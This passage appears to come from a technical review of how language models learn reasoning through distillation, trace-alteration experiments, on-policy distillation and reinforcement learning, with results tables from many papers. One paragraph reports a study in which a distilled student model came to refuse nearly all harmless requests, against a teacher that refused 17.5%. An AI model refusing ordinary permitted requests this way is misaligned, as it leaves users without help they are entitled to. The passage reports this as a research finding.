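*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and reports that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But when training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and reasoning improved more slowly than format changed.

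*Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5B model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks, and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The starting model had already learned from R1's traces, so these gains were in addition to those from copying. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum.

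Refuting Yue and colleagues would require problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts and the trained model solves. Higher accuracy after long training is not enough, because they also found that accuracy kept rising. A model might learn to solve such problems by mastering easier ones first, but with a fixed set of questions and eight attempts at each, this may happen too rarely to detect.

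### Why the trials disagree

Javaheri and colleagues got the opposite result from DeepSeek, but they also used far fewer traces. The medium-difficulty question set they used for their weaker students yields about 8,000 traces, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000. Extra traces for the same questions did not help their 0.5B student, which scored 47.4% on GSM8K with one trace per question, 46.4% with three and 46.0% with eight. They did not test whether training on a hundred times as many questions would help, though this would expose a student to many more methods.

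The effect of the teacher's strength is harder to judge. When Javaheri and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B student a teacher that had learned from R1, the student's score fell from 80.1% to 76.1%, and with Qwen3-14B as the teacher it fell to 54.4%. They relate the general problem to earlier findings that students struggle to learn from much more capable teachers. But their tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and strong reasoning models write far more. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking on a set of competition problems. A student that copies such long traces will often reach the limit before it answers. The scores fit this explanation, because the student taught by Qwen3-14B still solved 83.5% of the easy GSM8K problems but only 38.2% of the harder MATH-500 problems.

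The same limit affects their check with a larger model. A Qwen2.5-32B model trained by an advanced form of reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, while one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. On MATH-500 the distilled model scored 90.2%, compared with the 94.3% that DeepSeek measured for its distilled 32B model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Scores on these benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so they are weak evidence about the hard problems on which DeepSeek found the largest gaps.

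Under other conditions, Xu, Sang and colleagues beat direct reinforcement learning with an 8B teacher. That teacher was smaller than the one most of Javaheri and colleagues' students had, so teacher size alone does not decide the result.

Neither the model family nor earlier exposure to reasoning text explains the conflict. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in the Llama and Gemma models as well as in most Qwen models. The Qwen models may have gained so little from copying traces before reinforcement learning because they had already learned much of the same material from earlier reasoning text.

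The difficulty of the problems probably matters more. Qwen2.5-3B solved 75% of GSM8K before any training, so it already had many successes to reinforce. Many small models rarely solve AIME problems, so a strong teacher can provide solutions they would be unlikely to find. The gap in DeepSeek's trial was largest on AIME 2024 and smallest on MATH-500, which fits this explanation.

### Counting the teacher's training

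DeepSeek's description of distillation as economical leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, R1. That training took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to creating data for fine-tuning, and 41,000 to R1 itself. The total excludes the pretraining of the 671-billion-parameter base model.

DeepSeek does not report how many GPU hours the 32B student's reinforcement learning took, whereas the developers of Qwen3 later published the hours for a similar comparison. R1-Zero's training allows a rough estimate because it ran for about as many steps with the same number of attempts per step, and R1-Zero uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, not many more than the student. The student's run may therefore have taken up to about 100,000 GPU hours, or much less if its answers were shorter. On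 this estimate, training R1 to teach a single student would have taken more GPU hours than training the student directly. However, DeepSeek distilled six students from the same examples, so R1's training comes to about 25,000 GPU hours per student, and R1 was also useful in its own right.

Long traces also take more computation to train on. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers. Students of the same size usually learned more from traces, but for the same training computation, a larger student trained on plain answers generally did better. Traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks, with students of 7 billion parameters or more.

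### What "distillation beats reinforcement learning" means

DeepSeek found that a small model learned more from 800,000 examples written by a much stronger model than from about 5 million of its own attempts. This comparison does not count the stronger model's training. The advantage was greatest on problems that small models rarely solve. The result does not show that imitation is the better way to learn from a given set of questions, and imitation was slightly worse than reinforcement learning in most of the models that Javaheri and colleagues tested.

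The teachers in all three trials had been trained by reinforcement learning, so the trials compare a student that assigns credit for itself with one that copies a larger model that has already done so. The result therefore doesn't show that models can learn to reason without reward. DeepSeek expects that going beyond the best existing models will still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

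## Experiments that alter the reasoning trace to see what is copied

A student trained on a teacher's reasoning traces could learn new facts, correct steps for certain kinds of problems, or general habits such as checking results and backtracking from dead ends. To tell these apart, researchers damage one feature of the traces, train a student on the damaged traces, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

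Early attempts to copy strong language models mostly transferred style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation made open models sound more like ChatGPT and follow instructions better, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing this gap. ChatGPT did not yet write long reasoning traces, so these models mostly copied finished answers.

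### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning on even a small number of long reasoning traces improved accuracy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces, and it scored 50% on AIME 2024. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.7% for the same model before such training. Adding "Wait" whenever the s1 model would have ended its reasoning raised its score to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 examples. It proposes that the pretrained model already has the mathematical knowledge, and that a few well-chosen traces show it how to use that knowledge.

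Li, Cao and colleagues found support for this idea when they compared each student with the model it started from. After fine-tuning on 17,000 of R1's traces, a student's single answer was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the traces. Copying therefore helped most where the model could already find a solution some of the time. Part of the gain may come from fitting several attempts into one answer. One student's average answer to AIME problems grew from 825 to 15,902 tokens.

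These results do not show where the existing skill came from. If Qwen2.5 had already been trained on other models' reasoning traces, the thousand examples partly brought back a skill it had earlier learned by copying.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues also took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, made several altered versions of them and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They averaged each trained model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

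| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

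(The paper gives the first average as 56.7%, but the four underlying scores average 54.2%.) The last three changes altered only the thinking, not the written solution that follows it.

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. They have good evidence that order matters, since shuffling the steps removed most of the 12-point gain even though every step was kept. The student trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its answers with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was any earlier step to reconsider.

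The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. When 70% of digits are random, the original digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies will still assign the highest probability to the original digit. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can learn nothing about arithmetic from them, which may explain the sudden collapse. Similarly, a trace with a wrong answer can consist mostly of sound steps. Swapping in steps from other problems changes the content as well as the structure.

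Small differences in the table also mean little. Three AIME questions account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between traces with correct answers and traces with wrong ones. But *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) repeated this comparison with other teachers, students and science questions, and traces with wrong answers remained competitive.

In calculation tasks, the content of the steps matters more than the wording. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in traces for multiplication and similar problems, and this had little effect on accuracy. The traces served mainly to store intermediate results.

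### Traces from another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The correct traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's own trace was valid. In a second training set, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had a search trace from a different maze.

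On mazes without loops, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces solved 56.2%, although the swapped-trace model never wrote a valid trace. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces could be worse than training on either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, gave broadly similar results.

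Reinforcement learning did not make the traces more meaningful either. It raised the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Swapped traces gave much worse results in a test with arithmetic word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

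| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces and a model that writes no trace both solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. On problems with 23 operations, both did little better than a program that always answers zero, which scores about 15%. A relevant trace therefore became essential as the problems got longer. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no harm, so the trace did not have to be fully readable.

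Neither experiment explains why an irrelevant trace helped so much in the mazes and not at all in arithmetic. But the maze result does show that a gain from training on traces does not prove that the student has learned the procedure they describe.

### Looking beyond the score

These alterations show which features a trace needs for a student to learn from it, but a benchmark score does not show how the student reaches its answers. Even for the arithmetic model trained only on correct traces, 31.6% of correct answers to problems with 23 operations came with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues add that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

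They also tested whether the model plans which quantities to calculate. On the original problems, it almost never calculated an unnecessary one, which is consistent with planning. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes made extra calculations, and 89% to 97% of these were steps toward answering the original question. The model had partly learned which quantity such problems usually ask for.

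A few studies examine the student's attention and internal representations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after training on a teacher's traces, a Llama model focused its attention on more of the same sentences as the teacher. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found that students trained on correct and on incorrect traces had similar internal representations, which differed from those of the starting model. Both findings suggest that students learn more than wording, but similar attention or representations do not prove that two models carry out the same reasoning.

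### Habits that help reinforcement learning

Copied habits can affect a student's later learning more than its immediate accuracy. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

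Qwen already checked its results and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of traces, similar to DeepSeek's cold start for R1, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces, which showed up to four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. With traces that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Traces with the same habits but only wrong solutions worked equally well. Empty traces, or traces of the same length filled with placeholders, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone did not help.

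Copying the traces helped Llama explore by giving it methods it otherwise rarely tried, and reinforcement learning selected among them. When the traces showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Since the solutions were wrong, Llama cannot have gained by memorising answers.

Countdown is an unusually favourable test because it consists largely of trying combinations and checking them. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in these habits, and it again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. It did not when the training text was similar but contained few of the habits. However, the final test was still Countdown.

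### Long traces and small students

Small models often fail to benefit from the long traces that contain these habits. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

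| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |

The words whose probabilities changed most in training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so a small student may learn the phrases that accompany checking without learning to check. The 3B Qwen model did better when trained on a mixture of one long trace to four short ones than on either kind alone, reaching 45.9%.

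How well a small model learns from long traces may also depend on what it already knows and how many traces it is trained on. The gap was smaller in a 1.5B model that specialised in mathematics, and Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that most small models lack the necessary knowledge. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained another 1.5B mathematics model on 78,000 correct traces from an open collection, and it scored 80.4% on MATH-500. The 3B student trained on 7,500 long traces scored 56.2% on MATH.

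A correct trace can therefore be a poor example for a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this by giving the student the beginning of a correct trace and counting how often it finishes the solution.

### A teacher rewarded for its explanations

A teacher can also learn to write traces that suit its student. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7B teacher each question together with its solution and asked it to explain how to get from one to the other. The reward for an explanation is

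r = [mean log p + α min log p] − λ [mean KL + α max KL]

where p is the probability that a student model gives to each token of the solution after reading the question and the explanation, and α and λ are constants. The first bracket rewards explanations that make the solution predictable. The teacher could achieve this by simply repeating the solution, so the second bracket compares, at each token of the explanation, the predictions of the teacher, which knows the solution, with those of the student, which does not. It penalises steps that would make sense only to someone who knew the answer.

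Training avoids the usual exploration problem because the teacher does not have to find a solution and every explanation receives an informative reward. Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the explanations and compared them with students trained on edited traces from R1, a far larger model. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Student and number of questions | Before | R1's traces | 7B teacher's explanations |
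|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B, 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

A good teacher therefore doesn't have to be good at solving the problems itself. But the small teacher was not independent of R1, because it had first trained briefly on an open set of R1's traces. Even before its own reinforcement learning, its best explanations gave students 90% of the improvement that R1's traces did.

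Showing a model the answer does not reliably produce good traces without such a reward. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), student models got worse when the model that wrote their traces was consistently shown the answers. Zelikman and colleagues' rationalisation, which also reveals the answer, had mixed results.

### Failed traces as negative examples

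Developers usually discard traces with wrong answers. Training a student to copy such traces can work, as the alteration experiments showed, but it ignores the fact that they failed. Xu, Peng and colleagues used this information in a second round of training, with 53,000 pairs of a correct trace y₊ and a wrong trace y₋ for the same problem. The loss is

L = −log π(y₊ | x)/|y₊| + α log π(y₋ | x)/|y₋|

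where |y| is the length of a trace in tokens. Minimising it makes correct traces more likely and wrong ones less likely. With α at 1 and a high learning rate, training collapsed and both kinds of trace became very unlikely. Correct and wrong traces share much of their wording, so penalising one can suppress the other. Setting α to 0.8 prevented the collapse.

The second round raised the 1.5B student's average on five benchmarks from 45.8% to 49.5%. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which had trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 48.6%. More copying of correct traces would probably not have produced the second round's gain, since accuracy had levelled off after about five passes through them.

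Penalizing wrong traces adds a rough form of credit assignment that copying alone lacks, because it makes steps that appear mainly in those traces less likely. But as in GRPO, every token of a wrong trace receives the same penalty.

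## Experiments in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts

A teacher model can score each token of an attempt separately, unlike outcome reward or a penalty on failed traces. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and learns from the probability the teacher gives to each token. Like DAgger, the method corrects the student in situations it reaches itself, and it resembles kickstarting without the reward.

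### A score for every token

In the version that Thinking Machines use, training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt, and the program stores the probability π_S that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and returns the probability π_T that it would have given to the same token at the same point. This takes a single pass, because the teacher writes nothing itself.
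3. Each token receives the penalty log π_S − log π_T.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

In any given situation, the average penalty over the tokens the student might write equals the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4, and the student adds first and writes "5 × 4 = 20". If this is three tokens long, the scores might be:

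| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| × 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| = 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the first token, where the student went wrong. The wrong answer earns a tiny reward because it follows correctly from what comes before it. Outcome reward would have given all three tokens the same penalty. Thinking Machines show a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, in which the teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning but not the wrong answer at the end.

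### Reinforcement learning and teacher scores from the same checkpoint

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two kinds of credit directly. An 8B model that had already been trained to copy a larger model's outputs was trained further on mathematics and programming problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
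|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | 42.0% | 55.6% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting the teacher's training. It raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. The developers conclude that the teacher expanded what the student can explore, but each gain is one problem out of 30.

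Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in October 2025. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning traces, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimated by extrapolation that further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million traces to reach the same score.

They estimated that this extra fine-tuning would take 1.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for the student, plus 3.4 × 10²¹ for a teacher to write the traces. On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ for student and teacher together. That is about a ninth of the compute if the traces already existed and about a thirtieth if they did not. Both ratios compare an actual run with a predicted one, and the figure for reinforcement learning comes from Qwen's report. The total for on-policy distillation is an overestimate, because they counted the teacher's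 compute as if it were a 32B model but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better.

In a second trial, the teacher and student started from the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Thinking Machines trained the teacher by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to train the student, which matched it in fewer than 10 steps. The student could also learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches, so they estimate that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation than the teacher. In another run, a student that made 5,120 attempts at a single problem came close to the teacher's AIME score.

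### Why the student need not look ahead

Thinking Machines set the discount factor to zero, so each token was trained only on its own penalty, not on anything that happened later. An agent that learned from reward this way would never learn to pick up the key in Key-to-Door. The student's long solutions still improved, and larger discount factors did not help.

The explanation is that a teacher trained on outcomes has already looked ahead. Suppose its training maximises the expected reward R minus β times the KL divergence from a starting model π₀. The best possible policy then gives a complete response y the probability

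π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use this result for whole responses. To get the probability of a single token a in situation s, add up the probabilities of all responses that continue with a, and divide by the total for all responses that pass through s. This gives

log [π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = [V(s, a) − V(s)] / β

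with V(s) = β log E₀[exp(R/β) | s], where E₀ averages over the ways the starting model could finish the text. V is an optimistic measure of the reward to expect from a situation, and V(s, a) is its value after token a. The difference between the two is the token's advantage. The log-ratio of the trained policy to its starting point therefore equals the advantage divided by the penalty weight.

In the earlier example, the model succeeds in 25% of its attempts, but in 75% of those that begin with an equation. With β at 0.1, ideal outcome training makes that opening three times as common, just as copying the model's own successes did. A student that is still identical to the starting model therefore receives a score of log 3, or about 1.1, as soon as it begins the equation, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens away. Restating the question receives a score of zero if it has no effect on success.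 The scores shrink as the student approaches the teacher and reach zero when the two agree. A student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it over the whole solution, so training can adjust each token without counting the scores of later ones.

### What kind of teacher carries credit

The identity holds exactly only for an ideal teacher. Real training stops before the optimum, and it mostly shapes the teacher's behaviour in situations the teacher reaches, which may not include the student's mistakes. A teacher that began as a different model also differs from the student in knowledge and phrasing, so part of each score is unrelated to success. An opening that works for a strong teacher may also be a bad choice for a student that can't complete the task from there.

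Most importantly, the teacher must have learned from outcomes. Xu, Sang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their training method, which had given a 1.7B student better results than direct reinforcement learning. The full method trains the teacher by reinforcement learning, warms up the student on the teacher's outputs, and ends with on-policy distillation. The scores are for MATH.

| Student's training | 8B teacher | 14B teacher |
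|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| No warm-up | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Warm-up only, no on-policy distillation | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Teacher without reinforcement learning on the task | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The student reached 75.9% with direct reinforcement learning. Training the teacher on outcomes made by far the largest difference, and using a bigger teacher did not make up for skipping that training. In the Llama family, an 8B student reached 59.8% with direct reinforcement learning, 55.4% with a 70B teacher that had not been trained on outcomes, and 62.1% with the same teacher after that training.

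The warm-up has a smaller effect. It appeared with both teachers, but it is uncertain because the standard errors are around one point. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that updates are noisy when the student and teacher have little in common. If the student is almost sure of a token that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability, the penalty for that token is nearly 14, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

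From these results, the paper derives a rule for using a limited number of problems with checkable answers. Sparse outcome reward should first train the model best able to explore, usually the larger one, and dense token scores should then compress what it has learned into the smaller one. After that, outcome reward becomes useful to the student again. In a version that held back half of the problems, reinforcement learning on the held-back half raised the distilled student from 75.4% to 78.5%, while training again on the first half left it at 75.7%. But using the held-back half to train the teacher instead of the student was only 0.8 points better, so the rule matters much less once the student has a good start.

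### When looking ahead makes things worse

With a discount factor of one, each token's training signal would also include the penalties on all later tokens, which adds noise. If the penalties vary independently, the noise in their sum grows with the square root of their number, so for the first token of a 10,000-token attempt it is 100 times as large as the noise in a single penalty.

Counting future penalties can also push the student in the wrong direction. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) proved this in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* using a path through a branching tree, where the goal is to turn left at every fork. The teacher almost always turns left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere, so it agrees with the teacher after a wrong first turn and disagrees at every fork after a right one. A student that counts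 future penalties therefore learns to take the wrong turn. The number of updates it needs to recover grows exponentially with the square of the path's length, whereas the number needed by a student that ignores the future grows only slightly faster than the length itself.

Future penalties measure disagreement with the teacher, not failure. The teacher's probability for the first turn already reflects what follows from it.

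Strauss and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model learning when to refuse requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of harmless requests, but a student that looked ahead came to refuse nearly all of them, because refusals are short and formulaic and the two models' predictions differ little on them. Looking ahead can help when a problem has several solutions, because it steers the student toward one that the two models already agree on.

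They also identify a weakness of reverse KL unrelated to length. It weights each token's update by the student's own probability, so it is slow to teach tokens that the student rarely writes. In a test on programming libraries released after the student, forward KL taught the new function names quickly, while reverse KL did poorly. Teacher scores are thus a poor substitute for exploration, which may be one reason to let the student copy complete traces first.

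### Agreement on wrong paths

The identity also implies that an ideal teacher has nothing to teach once an attempt can no longer succeed, because every next token then has the same value and the teacher's probabilities equal the starting model's. In practice, a teacher's probabilities may also match the student's after a mistake that could still be corrected, because the text so far makes the next step predictable.

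In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found long stretches of close agreement between student and teacher in more than 60% of the attempts they examined. Updates from these stretches, and from the text after them, contributed less to the main direction of learning. They therefore ended an attempt once the divergence between student and teacher had stayed low for long enough. This cut the average length from 1,480 to 596 tokens, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 31.1%. Stopping at random points or at a fixed length gave worse results. The accuracy gain is small, but the result shows that about 60% of the tokens were unnecessary. Low divergence alone does not show whether an attempt has gone wrong or is going well, but further scoring would add little in either case.

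### A teacher that has seen the answer

If no stronger teacher is available, a copy of the student with the solution added to its prompt can serve as the teacher. The same mathematics supports this idea, since conditioning a model on the success of its attempt would change its token probabilities in the same way as outcome training with a small β.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3 models. The student saw only the problem and wrote one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens. A frozen copy of the model, which had also read the solution, scored the attempt. The benchmark scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

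| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on traces | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

In a test on the 4B model, self-distillation roughly matched GRPO's accuracy while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. The accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods, especially since each score is the best of several checkpoints.

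Later tests suggest that the solution contributes little. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that it makes the teacher a better solver. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 12 of its first attempts, the solution raised accuracy from 1% to 64%. It also raised the rate at which the model recovered from a student's mistake from 66% to 88.5%. But when asked whether a student's partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of the wrong ones. They could finish the problem correctly without noticing where the student had gone wrong.

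The largest gains came when the teacher ran in Qwen3's reasoning mode and the student did not, and the teacher did not need to see the solution. In this setup, teachers that saw only the problem produced better students than teachers that also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 points at 8B. When teacher and student used the same mode, there was no lasting gain. The student was mainly learning to reason in its ordinary mode as it already could in reasoning mode. Zhao and colleagues had reported that only their teacher's prompt used the reasoning format.

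Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, reached the same conclusion and tested the theory behind the method. They proved that with an ideal teacher, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning would initially change the student in the same direction. In Qwen3 models, however, self-distillation updates often pointed away from the direction that would have raised reward on new problems, and they always matched that direction less closely than GRPO updates did.

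They also re-examined a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt and any error messages from running the code. SDPO's published programming results came from the problems it had trained on. On new problems, SDPO lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised the accuracy of all three by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

Giving the teacher the answer can even harm the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation (2026), cites a relative loss of up to 17% in models that reason at length. A teacher given the answer no longer hesitates, so its scores discourage the student from reconsidering its steps. The review rates the bare final answer as the riskiest information to give the teacher.

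### Going past the teacher

To get past the ceiling on imitation, Yang and colleagues train the student to go further in the direction that the teacher's own training took. Their target is

log π = log π_T + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π₀) + constant

where λ = 1 is ordinary on-policy distillation. If outcome training doubled a token's probability from 20% to 40%, setting λ to 1.25 raises it to about 46%. For an ideal teacher, this is the policy that outcome training would have reached with a weaker penalty, β/λ instead of β.

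In one experiment, the teacher was a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four mathematics competitions, and the student reached 46.5% with ordinary distillation. With λ at 1.25, the student reached 48.0%, while another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the teacher to 46.9%. With λ at 1.5, training could become unstable, perhaps because the student exploited errors in the teacher's probabilities. With a 30B teacher that scored 59.7%, the technique improved a 4B student from 42.6% to 45.3%.

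Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, transferred the effect of reinforcement learning from a small model to a larger one. They measured how this training had changed a 4B model's preference for each token, added that difference to the preferences of an 8B model that had not had the training, and used the result as the teacher.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
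|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| 8B student taught directly by the 4B model | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| 8B student taught by the transferred difference | 51.8% | 60.9% |

In mathematics, the student outperformed the model whose training it had drawn on, which is hard to explain unless the difference contains credit that is useful to models other than the one that learned it. Some of that credit may be for general habits, since Yu and colleagues found that the difference put most weight on tokens for planning and checking the work.

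## What developers' training reports show about cold starts and distillation

Companies that build large language models often publish reports on how they trained them. These reports cover much larger systems than most academic experiments do, but they describe real projects rather than controlled trials. Developers tend to change the data, the reward and the method together and keep what works. A report is most useful when it gives scores for the same model after each stage of training.

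### Reward alone on a very large model

*DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, the best-known case of a language model learning to reason from outcome reward. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

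DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so V3-Base probably had plenty of successes to learn from. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, and the model still learned even though attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. Gandhi and colleagues had to give Llama similar habits by training it to copy examples.

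However, V3-Base had already learned a good deal by copying. DeepSeek says that its pretraining text contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows what outcome reward can add to a model trained on many examples of reasoning, but not what reward could do without them.

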